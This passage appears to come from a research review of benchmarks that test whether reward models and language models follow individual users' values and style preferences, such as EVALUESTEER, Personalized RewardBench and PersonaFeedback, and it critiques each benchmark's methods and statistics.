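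In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in written answers. They put 59 questions on economic issues from a Pew survey to three open base models and the post-trained version of each. The models answered in their own words as members of groups such as Republicans or Protestants, and an LLM judge matched each answer to a survey option. The post-trained models' answer distributions differed from the real ones by 0.37 to 0.46 on average, while a uniform guess, which treats every option as equally popular, would have differed by only 0.27. The base models did about as well as the uniform guess on this measure and clearly better on one that gives credit for near misses.

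Post-trained models were generally better when asked to estimate the percentages directly. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, with an average distance of 0.14, though the researchers tested it only on this task. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), human guesses were off by 0.25 and GPT-4's by 0.20. Human performance is a low standard here because, as the paper notes, people are known to be poor at predicting the opposite party's opinions.

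Training can bring a model's answers closer to a population's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on survey results. The fine-tuned model's average distance from the public's answers was 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. It did worse than the original on a test of general knowledge. Jo's target was the American public as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the model could switch between groups on request.

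### Do these tests reward stereotypes?

A model tested on predicting a group's most common answer can get a perfect score by attributing the typical conservative view to every conservative. Training a model on that score would teach it to stereotype. People often don't hold their group's typical view. Liu, Diab and Fried calculated from a Pew survey that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

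This objection seems correct for tests with one right answer per group, although it matters more for some groups than others. People mostly join r/prolife because they share a view on abortion, so expecting that view from a member is hardly a stereotype, but nothing similar unites the members of r/AskWomen. GPT-4o chose its answer after reading a few dozen comments, which can't show how many members would disagree with it, let alone how many women would.

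The best reply is to score the whole spread of answers, which Grief-Albert and colleagues did partly for this reason. A model that turns a 60/40 split into 95/5 still gets the most common answer right, but its distance from the group is 0.35. Measuring the spread also let them find two errors that a test of the most common answer could easily have missed. Post-trained models made groups about twice as different from each other as they really are, while base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their true size.

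Test designers can also include personas whose opinions are unusual for their group, so that models relying on stereotypes score worse. They can describe the group by its measured values instead of its name, as with the value profiles in *VALUEFLOW*. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model generate several perspectives within each group, predict a spread of answers for each perspective and then combine the predictions. This allows for disagreement within a group such as older rural women.

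A good score on the spread may still depend on how the prompt describes the group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common kinds of persona prompt, including an explicit label such as "a Hispanic woman" and a name such as "Ms. Garcia", and warns that small differences in wording can change the results. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) questions whether persona prompts capture the variety within a group or only trigger superficial associations with its name. Testing several versions of the prompt would at least show how much a score depends on the wording.

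Scoring a model on the spread of a group's views answers the objection for simulated surveys, where researchers want to learn about the group. It doesn't justify using a group label to decide how to answer one person. If a Catholic user asks for advice about an unplanned pregnancy, a model that picks a view at random in proportion to Catholic opinion assumes as much about her as one that always gives the majority view.

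## Testing whether a reward model follows a stated profile

In October 2025, Ghate and colleagues released EVALUESTEER, the benchmark that the earlier question about family comes from. It gives a reward model one real person's survey answers, so the model doesn't have to infer that person's views from a group label. The model then has to pick which of two responses the person would prefer. Elle had found that describing a group barely changed what reward models preferred, but a line about a group contains far less information than a hundred statements about an individual.

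### One comparison

Ghate and colleagues print a full example, shortened here:

- Question: "Should I believe in God?"
- Relevant value statement: "God is not important in my life."
- Style preferences: detailed, sophisticated, tentative and warm answers.
- Answer A: Belief is a personal decision. Faith gives some people comfort and community, while others find meaning in relationships, hobbies or a philosophy such as humanism.
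- Answer B: Belief is a personal decision. For many people, faith is a source of purpose, moral guidance and comfort in hard times.
- Correct choice: A.

The relevant statement is one of about 115 in this user's profile and appears between an entry on economic priorities and one on the meaning of religion. The researchers say a profile usually contains about 200 statements. Most of the others in this profile have nothing to do with God and cover topics such as confidence in the World Bank and how often robberies happen in the neighbourhood.

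Answer A barely argues against belief, but it counts as correct because it fits the user better than Answer B does. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is sometimes small. On abortion, for instance, the answer that fits less well may only be more neutral.

The profile also contradicts itself. This user doesn't want homosexuals as neighbours but thinks homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. Such profiles were more likely because the researchers sorted survey respondents into categories using the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then chose the person with the most varied answers from each category. Stereotypes are little help in predicting what such a person wants, which is good for a test of steerability, but these users are probably less consistent than most people.

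The prompts are opening messages from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For each of 24 survey questions, the researchers looked for a message on the same subject and checked the match by hand. A language model then wrote answers supporting opposite positions and rewrote them in contrasting styles.

### How 24 questions become 165,888 comparisons

The benchmark combines 18 value profiles with 16 style profiles, which gives 288 users. The 16 style profiles cover every combination of the four style choices (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth).

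For each question and each of the four style contrasts, there are four answers, because each of two positions appears in each of two styles. Four answers can form six pairs, so the total is

$$18 \times 16 \times 24 \times 4 \times 6 = 165{,}888$$

For any one user, the six pairs divide like this:

| How the two answers differ | Pairs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only in values | 2 | The one that fits the user's values |
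| Only in style | 2 | The one in the user's preferred style |
| In both, and one answer fits the user on both | 1 | That answer |
| In both, and each answer fits the user on one | 1 | Depends on the priority stated in the prompt |

In the last kind of pair, one answer fits the user's values and the other fits the user's style preferences. If the prompt doesn't say which takes priority, the answer that fits the user's values counts as correct.

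The benchmark has only 576 different pairs of answers, each of which appears 288 times with different profiles, so the total makes it sound larger than it is. For example, a model's result on belief in God depends on a single question, however many profiles the researchers combine it with.

The October 2025 version lists 11 prompt settings. Of the first six, one gives the model no profile, one gives only values, one gives only style, and three give both. Those three differ in whether the prompt prioritizes values, prioritizes style or states no priority. The other five settings repeat the ones that include a profile, but tell the model to reason step by step before choosing. Trained reward models only output a score, so the researchers tested them only in the first six settings. The abstract of a later revision lists 16 settings, but the scores below are from the October 2025 version.

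There is also an oracle setting, in which the model sees only the profile entries that matter for the pair. In the example, that would be the statement about God.

### Accuracy with the full profile

Ghate and colleagues tested four LLM judges and two trained reward models from the developer Skywork. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Style only | Both, no priority | Both, values first | Both, style first | Both, values first, with reasoning |
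|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (judge) | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 62.5 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (judge) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.6 | 62.8 | 54.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-3-8B (trained) | 59.8 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 62.9 | – |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (trained) | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 58.6 | – |

GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning and values first, scores highest at 73.5%, about halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results are weak evidence about how well current judges handle a long profile.

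The two commercial judges did best. The trained reward models did about as well as the judges of similar size, with Skywork-Qwen slightly ahead of Qwen-2.5-7B and Skywork-Llama slightly behind Llama-3.1-8B. Only two trained reward models were tested, both from one developer, so it's hard to generalize to others.

The models differed more clearly in which part of the profile they used. Given only the user's values, Skywork-Llama scored 49.8% and Skywork-Qwen 52.5%, well below their scores with style only. Ghate and colleagues conclude that trained reward models make better use of style and LLM judges make better use of values. But Qwen-2.5-7B, an LLM judge, also did better with style, scoring about 62% with style only and 53% with values only. Values helped GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini more than style did, so the ability to use values may depend more on a model's capability than on its type.

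With no profile, the two Skywork models scored about 46% and 45%, which is worse than guessing. A model with no profile prefers the same answer for every user. On pairs that differ only in style, it should therefore be right half the time, because for every user who wants long answers there is an otherwise identical user who wants short ones. The shortfall must therefore come from values, where the positions these models favoured by default suited fewer than half of the users.

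The gain from a profile should be measured from that starting point. Adding the full profile raised Skywork-Qwen's accuracy by about 17 points, so a trained reward model can make some use of a profile.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. With values first, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 6 points and Qwen's by 2, but lowered Gemini's slightly and Llama's by 5. Ghate and colleagues suspect that Gemini's score fell because they turned off its built-in thinking and limited its output to 800 tokens. They suggest that Llama is less able to recognize which values matter.

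Reasoning mainly helped with values. When the prompt put style first, GPT-4.1 mini scored 2 points lower with reasoning than without it. This is probably because a model can detect that an answer is long without reasoning, but may need several steps to connect a survey statement to an answer. In one comparison about belief in God, GPT-4.1 mini first chose the reply that focused on the benefits of faith. When told to reason, it wrote that God was not important to the user and that the user was not active in any church, and it switched to the correct answer.

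One of the detailed findings is doubtful. According to the paper, accuracy was about the same for three of the style contrasts and about 3 points lower for warmth. But for every model, the scores for length, confidence and reading difficulty match to within about 0.01 points in every setting, which would be a remarkable coincidence for three different sets of answers. They also conflict with the scores by value quadrant. With both parts of the profile and no priority, Skywork-Qwen averages 61.9% over the four style contrasts, yet it scores at least 62.4% in every quadrant. If both breakdowns cover the same comparisons, that can't be right. Perhaps the three matching rows are really overall averages, in which case the paper doesn't show how those three contrasts compare. (The table above uses the row for length.)

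### Why the score is so much higher with only the relevant entries

In the oracle setting, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. Ghate and colleagues conclude that models can tell which answer fits a value when shown the relevant entry, but have trouble identifying and using that entry in a full profile. This is plausible because the two settings use the same questions and answers and differ only in the profile.

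However, the 99% is partly a result of filtering, because the researchers kept an item only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly in the oracle setting. If GPT-4.1 had been right on 90% of the original items, removing the other 10% would have raised its score to 100% without any change in its ability. GPT-4.1 mini is closely related to GPT-4.1, so the same items are probably easy for it too.

The filter is useful because it removes many pairs whose answers don't differ in the intended way, and a wrong choice on such a pair isn't evidence about the model. But the items it keeps are ones that become easy once the model knows which profile entry matters, and many real questions aren't like that. The gap of about 25 points is therefore a poor estimate of how much better a chatbot would do if it saw only the relevant part of a user's profile. An oracle score on unfiltered items, or on items checked by people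 rather than by a model, would be a fairer ceiling.

Another problem is that the full profile can contain evidence that the oracle setting leaves out. The user in the first example also believes that religion is more about following norms and ceremonies than about doing good, and more about life after death than about this world. In the comparison where reasoning helped GPT-4.1 mini, the reasoning included the user's views that their own religion is the only acceptable one and that children should learn religious faith. Someone who knew all this might be unsure which answer the user would like. The benchmark bases the correct answer on one statement, so a model can lose points for taking the others into account.

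A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could start with the relevant statement, then add either 100 statements about unrelated subjects, such as trade unions and crime, or other statements about religion. If the unrelated statements lowered accuracy to about 75%, the problem would be finding the relevant statement. If accuracy fell mainly when they added the statements about religion, the problem would be weighing conflicting evidence, and some of the "errors" might be reasonable judgments.

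Given this gap, an obvious improvement is to select the relevant profile entries first and give the reward model only those. This is harder outside the oracle setting, where the researchers knew which survey question each pair of answers was based on. If a user asks whether her brother should move their mother into a care home, there is no survey question to identify the relevant entry. It could be about duty to parents, trust in institutions or money, and a system that picked the wrong one might do worse than one that was given the whole profile.

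### What reward models prefer by default

Ghate and colleagues also recorded which answers the models chose when given no profile. All six tended to prefer answers in which God was unimportant, national pride was low and greater respect for authority was undesirable. They also favoured answers that put self-expression and quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. They differed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

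On the Inglehart–Welzel map, this puts the models in the secular and self-expression quadrant. They leaned strongly toward secular values but only moderately toward self-expression. One reason may be that they also somewhat preferred answers expressing dissatisfaction with life and little political participation, which are on the survival side of the map.

The secular lean may partly be a preference for balance. In the example, the secular answer describes both believers and people who find meaning elsewhere, while the religious answer is mostly about the benefits of faith. A reward model trained to prefer even-handed answers to contested questions would choose the secular answer, and the benchmark would count this as a secular preference. Pairing each religious answer with an equally one-sided secular one would show how much of the lean remains.

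Ghate and colleagues attribute the leanings to the models' pretraining data and to the people who labelled their training examples. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models and found significant differences along several dimensions of human values, depending on which language model the developers had started from. A developer who collects balanced preference data could therefore still end up with a reward model that has the leanings of the language model it was built from.

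Giving the model a profile seems to overcome most of its secular default. With values first, GPT-4.1 mini was right 66.2% of the time for users in the traditional and survival quadrant and 68.3% for those in the secular and survival quadrant. With reasoning, the figures were 72.1% and 75.1%. The differences between the quadrants are small compared with the 25-point gap from the oracle setting, and with only 18 value profiles in total, a different choice of respondents might reverse them.

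By default, most of the models also preferred answers that were long, cold and hard to read, although Gemini clearly preferred short ones. The hard-to-read answers had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 21.9, well beyond a university degree, compared with 10.8 for the easy versions. The evidence on confidence is less clear. In their results, Ghate and colleagues report a preference for confident answers specifically in GPT-4.1 mini, but in their discussion they say that five of the six models lean toward long and confident answers.

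Ghate and colleagues warn that training other models with such reward models could entrench these preferences. A user who wants a short, warm answer in plain language would then have to steer against three defaults.

### When values and style conflict

Suppose a user with traditional values wants short answers, and a model must choose between a long answer that supports her views and a short one that doesn't. When prompts included a user's values and style preferences without ranking the two, all six models chose the style match more often than the value match. The gap averaged 33 percentage points and was largest for Skywork-Qwen, at 47. Ghate and colleagues interpret this as a hidden ranking in which style is more fundamental than values.

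The models' default preference for long answers can't explain this result. Half of the users want short answers, so a model that always chose the long one would match the user's preferred style only half the time.

The researchers also checked whether the models leaned toward style because the list of style statements is shorter. A full profile has about 200 value statements but only four style statements, so the relevant value is much harder to find than the relevant style. They repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value statement. The models still leaned significantly toward style, so the difference in length can't be the whole explanation.

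A remaining weakness is that the answers differ much more in style than in values. The language model that wrote the original answers was told to weave the value into an ordinary reply or, if that was difficult, to add it as a short example. The instructions for the style rewrites called for "maximum contrast". As a result, one answer in a pair can be over four times as long as the other, while both describe belief in God as a personal decision. Human annotators also found the styles easier to recognize, agreeing 98.8% of the time on whether an answer had the intended style and 84.4% of the time on whether it expressed the intended value.

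A model that weighted style and values equally would often choose the response that matches on style, because the responses differ more in style than in values. To show that models weight style above values, researchers would need pairs in which the two differences matter about equally to people.

The models' own values may add to this lean toward style. When a user's values and style preferences conflict, choosing against her values counts as following her style. A model that ignored the profile and always chose the secular answer would therefore appear to put style first for every religious user.

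It also isn't clear that a reward model is wrong to choose style over values. The benchmark counts the value match as correct by convention, but nobody asked the survey respondents what they would give up for a shorter answer. Someone who wants brief replies might prefer 50 neutral words to 200 that agree with her. Conflicts are a sixth of all comparisons, so a model that always followed style in conflicts and made no other mistakes would score 83% when the prompt states no priority. Reporting conflicts separately would keep this convention from affecting the score on the other comparisons.

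Ignoring a stated priority is a more serious failure. The correct answers are the same whether the prompt puts values first or states no priority, so the difference in scores between the two settings shows the effect of the instruction. Without reasoning, the instruction to put values first changed the six models' scores by between −1.7 and +0.9 points. It should have helped much more if the models had been choosing style only because the prompt stated no priority. With reasoning, the instruction raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 2.7 points.

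The accuracy scores don't fit well with the reported lean. When the prompt puts style first, the style match becomes the correct answer in conflicts. Skywork-Qwen's accuracy should then be almost 8 points higher than when the prompt states no priority, even if the model ignores the instruction completely, but it was only 0.2 points higher. The accuracy scores and the lean may cover different sets of comparisons, so it's safer not to calculate one from the other.

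Separate evidence suggests that models favour style when they have to infer a preference from examples. The forum post *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors* summarizes the Deep Value Benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), which tested nine models. For example, a user's past choices might all be both kind and formal, and the model then has to choose between a kind, informal option and an unkind, formal one. In such tests, the models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time on average.

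The user's past choices fit either explanation, so a model that follows style in this test is still consistent with the evidence, though most people would probably guess that the user cares more about kindness than formality. The models chose correctly when the prompt said which option expressed which value. This suggests that they could represent the values but didn't infer that the user cared about them.

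## Testing reward models on individual users' criteria

EVALUESTEER takes its users' values from a survey, but the people surveyed didn't write the benchmark's prompts or say what a good answer would contain. Other benchmarks start from a user's own question, history or profile, and define the correct answer as the one that suits that user better. This task is closer to what a chatbot does, but it can be harder to tell whether a reward model has adapted to the user or just picked the answer that is better in general.

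### One answer that meets the user's criteria and one that avoids them

Ma, Gao and colleagues released *Personalized RewardBench* in April 2026. The benchmark contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions that people had posted on Stack Exchange. The questions come from an earlier dataset, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025).

Each post on the site has a short title and a longer description of the problem, which averages about 145 to 170 words depending on the subject. Salemi and Zamani used the title as the question and hid the description. Gemini 1.5 Pro then extracted from the description the points that the user wanted an answer to cover, usually about five. These points are the user's rubric, and the user's earlier posts are the profile.

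For example, the rubric for the title "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of possible research methods and the effect on productivity.

For each question, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write two answers of up to 100 words. Both prompts included the question and ten of the user's past posts. The first prompt presented the rubric as things the user expected to see. The second presented the same rubric as things the user did not want, with an instruction to avoid them. A reward model is correct if it prefers the first answer.

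Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers had answers with problems rewritten, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table shows the range of average ratings across three subject areas.

| Quality | Answers meant to satisfy the rubric | Answers meant to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
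| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance to the question | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

### Choosing correctly without knowing the user

Ma and colleagues say that the two answers in a pair differ only in how well they fit the user. Fit with the rubric is the biggest difference, but the rejected answers also got lower ratings on every general quality, including helpfulness, where the gap was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

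In the paper's own example, the preferred answer tells a PhD student to talk openly with the supervisor and propose a change of direction. The rejected answer advises the student to move toward more interesting topics, but never says whether to tell the supervisor. A reader who knew nothing about this student could see that the rejected answer doesn't address the question.

In the main test, the reward models also see only the question and the two answers, not the student's profile, so they can't adapt their judgments to the student. The highest score was Gemini 3 Flash's 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. It scored 75.51% on society and culture and 72.36% on arts and entertainment. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65% and 74%. InternLM2-7B, a trained reward model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-5.1 in two of the three areas and 8 points better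 in the third.

Ma and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that reward models struggle with personalization. But if the answers differed only in personal fit, a model with no information about the user should score about 50%, so the scores are surprisingly high. The researchers attribute this to overlap between what individuals want and what most people want, such as clear structure and practical advice. They accept that in the PhD example, talking to the supervisor is also ordinary professional etiquette.

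They then argue that the remaining errors reflect personal preferences, because Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time when they gave it the profile and the rubric. That result shows that a model can judge the pairs when it has the rubric used to write them, not that it could work out the rubric from the user's past posts. Much of a rubric consists of details about the current problem that the user wrote in the hidden description, and a chatbot user would normally type those details into the prompt. In a sample of 100 questions, Salemi and Zamani's annotators gave the rubrics an average of 4.9 out of 5 for matching the descriptions, not for capturing lasting preferences.

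Ma and colleagues checked whether writing style revealed the correct answer. Simple classifiers trained only on stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", distinguished the two kinds of answer with up to 65% accuracy. Rewording every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so they don't seem to depend on particular phrasing. Neither check tests for differences in general helpfulness, because an answer that misses the question will still miss it after rewording.

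A model can come close to the top scores above on Personalized RewardBench without any information about users. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (July 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a checklist from a question and its candidate answers, which raised its accuracy on the benchmark from 53.7% to 73.3%. The training data ranked answers by general preference, so none of the gain came from learning about individuals. A version trained only to write checklists that separate the answers, with no data on which answer was better, still reached 72.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from fewer ties, which seem to count as errors.

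The larger problem is that each pair of answers appears with only one user, so a reward model that applies the same preferences to every user could in principle score 100%. The main test measures how well a reward model recognizes an answer that covers what the person asking probably wants, which is a useful ability but isn't steerability. In EVALUESTEER, by contrast, the same two answers appear with many profiles, and the correct choice changes with the profile.

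### Results with the profile included

Adding the user's past posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on questions and answers without any user history. Past posts are also indirect evidence, because the model has to infer from old problems what the user wants now.

Training a separate model, called a planner, to predict the rubric from the question and the user's past posts gave better results. With the predicted rubric in the input, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than without any profile. Some of that gain may come from the planner learning what people who ask such questions usually want, which doesn't require the user's history.

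They also trained five kinds of personalized reward model in two sizes, each with and without a profile. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, by as much as 7.4 points. For the 3-billion-parameter models, it did so in only five of 15. The average change over all 30 comparisons was a gain of 0.4 points, and in every subject area the highest score came from a model without a profile. (The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the appendix says that some of the models labelled "without profile" still received some information about the user.)

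Part of the explanation may be that the histories don't reveal much. Salemi and Zamani tested how well language models' own answers covered the rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.468 with no history, 0.471 with the user's past posts, and 0.374 with posts from a random other user. The large gap between the last two scores is therefore almost entirely due to harm from the wrong history rather than benefit from the right one. Adding a planner raised the score with the user's own posts to 0.534.

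### PersonaFeedback

A more direct approach is to give the reward model a written profile and have people decide which answer suits that profile. Tao, Zhu and colleagues did this in *PersonaFeedback* (June 2025). They expanded 20 real user profiles into a large set of fictional people, each with an occupation, personality and habits, and used 200 of them in the benchmark. Of its 8,298 comparisons, 4,457 use questions written for a particular persona, and the other 3,841 use general questions from chat logs.

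Nine annotators imagined being the person in the profile and chose the answer that was more personal and more helpful. The majority choice counts as correct. Tao and colleagues then sorted the comparisons by difficulty:

- Easy pairs set the answer that annotators had chosen against one that was generic or didn't fit the persona.
- Medium pairs contain two answers of similar quality, with agreement between annotators (kappa) above 0.6.
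- Hard pairs are similar but have a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers discarded pairs with lower agreement.

The label "hard" may be misleading. With nine votes and 50% agreement expected by chance, a unanimous vote gives a kappa of 1, an 8–1 vote gives 0.56 and a 7–2 vote gives 0.22. If Tao and colleagues calculated kappa for each pair in this way, the annotators were unanimous on every medium pair and only one of the nine disagreed on each hard pair. A model that gets 70% of the hard pairs right would then be much less accurate than the typical annotator.

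The table shows the accuracy of four of the seven trained reward models, with GPT-4.1 for comparison. All of them had the profile.

| Model | Persona questions, easy | Persona questions, medium | Persona questions, hard | General questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 83.7% | 73.1% | 67.8% | 81.6% | 77.4% |
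| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 72.2% | 67.6% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 54.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 72.9% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 80.0% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with persona-specific questions, but the best one clearly struggled only on the easy pairs. On the medium and hard pairs, it scored within about a point of GPT-4.1.

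The researchers also compared giving a model the full profile, a few retrieved "memories" (posts and reviews that matched the persona's interests), or nothing about the persona. The profile consistently gave the best results, while the memories were usually no better than giving the model nothing. In one case, a user from north-east China asked what to eat after skiing. The retrieved memories covered a fat-loss diet but not where the user lived, so the model couldn't take the cold climate or local food into account.

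This comparison is better evidence of steerability than a single accuracy score, because the answers stay the same and only the information about the user changes. But Tao and colleagues report it only for chat and reasoning models. Without a matching result for the trained reward models, readers can't tell how much of the 79% depends on the profile.

The profile may contribute little to this accuracy. One of the seven reward models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, also rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Choosing the answer it rated more helpful would be correct 70% of the time on persona questions and 73% on general ones, almost exactly the accuracy it achieved with the profile. On the easy persona questions, choosing the wordier answer would be correct 84% of the time, which matches or beats six of the seven reward models. Tao and colleagues argue that personalization is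 a separate quality because these ratings correlated little with the annotators' choices. However, they calculated that correlation across answers to different questions, which can hide a consistent difference between the two answers to each question.

Another shortcut is to prefer whichever answer mentions more of the profile. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found signs of this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer questions using relevant facts about real chatbot users. Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than a generic one. LLM judges rated the personalized answers higher than the annotators did. Several open-weight judges also gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, although such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

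The best judges' ratings had a correlation of about 0.37 with the annotators' ratings, and trained reward models reached about 0.3. These correlations are low, but so was the annotators' correlation with each other, at 0.325. The annotators were guessing what a stranger would like, as were those in PersonaFeedback, and people seem to disagree about that.

Two newer benchmarks for language models avoid some of these problems. Contributors to *BESPOKE* provide their own chat and search histories and write their own questions. Su, Liu and colleagues based *CoPA* on cases where one person's choice went against the community's consensus. If a reward model had to choose between the answer most people liked and the one that person liked, a preference for general quality would no longer help.

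### Do higher scores lead to better responses?

A benchmark score should predict how well a reward model improves other models' responses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists two benchmarks of general quality, RewardBench 2 and PPE, that also look at this link. Ma and colleagues tested it for personalization with six trained reward models, in two ways:

1. In best-of-N sampling, a small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one.
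2. In training, the reward model's scores guided reinforcement learning on the same small model, which then wrote one answer per question.

In both cases, a larger Qwen model scored how well the final answers covered each user's rubric. Without a reward model, the small model's answers scored 0.136 on average. The table gives averages over the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After training |
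|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Ma and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The benchmark's correlation was 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the training results. They also tested a similarly named older benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from *SynthesizeMe!* (2025). Correlations for its two parts, which are based on users of Chatbot Arena and of PRISM, ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

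The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a language model. With six models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers reply that each accuracy score is precise because it is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. But testing whether the scores predict anything requires more reward models, not more precise scores.

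One model, InternLM2-1.8B, also strongly affects the result. It came last on the benchmark, barely above chance, but second in both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Length may explain its downstream success. The benchmark limits answers to 100 words, while the downstream judge gives credit for covering the rubric and isn't told to penalize long answers, so a reward model that scores long answers higher could do well there.

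The paper emphasizes another measure, NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93 on it, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the older benchmark. By the paper's formula, a random ranking of six models would average about 0.70, and one with the best model first and the other five in random order would average 0.94. The benchmark's high NDCG therefore comes entirely from putting the best model, InternLM2-7B, first, which would happen by chance one time in six.

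The comparison with the older benchmark also favours the new one, because the downstream tests use the new benchmark's questions and rubrics. Testing both on questions from a third source would be fairer. Since the reward models were not given user profiles in the main benchmark test, even a strong correlation would be weak evidence that steerable reward models produce better personalized answers.

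Ma and colleagues also turned off the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and some of the training runs seem to have collapsed. After training with Skywork-V2-8B, the small model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.022 on society questions, down from 0.138 before training. Two of the six reward models made the small model worse on average. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which runs failed.

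The judge's accuracy is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues report that it agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but in those pairs one answer was written to cover the rubric and the other to avoid it. Salemi and Zamani used a Qwen model of the same size and a similar method to compare ordinary answers from two systems, and their judge agreed with people 73% of the time. Comparing the answers that two reward models pick from the same 16 drafts is probably closer to the second case.

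## Measuring whether people get the response they wanted

A model can score well on all of these tests and still disappoint its users, who have to find the right words to prompt it. Vafa and colleagues measured how well people do this in a study released in March 2025. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026), Fradkin, Si and Zervas used people's votes to estimate what users like, then simulated what would happen if a platform, rather than the user, gave the model that information.

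### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Suppose a user wants a short, warm message for her father's retirement and rates what she gets from 0 to 10. The best message anyone could write would get a 10. She tries two models and ends up with a 5 from each, for different reasons:

| | Best possible message | Best the model can write | What she gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
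|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Model A can write a message she would love, but she can't get it to. Model B gives her nearly the best it has. Vafa and colleagues split the total shortfall in the same way:

$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

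Here $r$ is the user's rating, $X$ is the set of all possible outputs, $S$ is the set of outputs the model can produce, and $h$ is the output the user ends up with. An asterisk marks the highest rating in a set.

The two gaps need different fixes. Model B's developer needs to improve its writing, while Model A's developer needs to improve how it interprets requests or give people another way to make them. A developer can also shrink the steerability gap by limiting what the model can produce. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image model to one random seed (the number that fixes the random part of the generation), people steered it more accurately, but it could no longer match images from other models as closely.

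In practice, nobody knows the middle number, the user's rating of the best message the model could write. To find it, researchers would have to search through everything the model could write and know exactly how the user would rate each message.

Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving participants a goal that the same model has already produced. The model can therefore match the goal exactly, so the producibility gap is zero. Any distance between the goal and the participant's result is the steerability gap.

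An experiment with fixed goals can't show why people fail to get the response they wanted. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 participants each tried to replicate one of 15 target images with a version of the image generator DALL-E. A copy could be poor because the participant described the target badly, because the model didn't follow the description, or because the model couldn't produce the target at all.

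In the reproduction task, the model can produce the goal output but may do so only rarely. Generative models usually make some choices at random, so even the original prompt might rarely produce that output again. Some of the measured gap is then due to chance. Running the original prompt several more times and having people rate how similar the results are to the goal would show how close anyone could reasonably expect to get.

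### Trying to reproduce a headline

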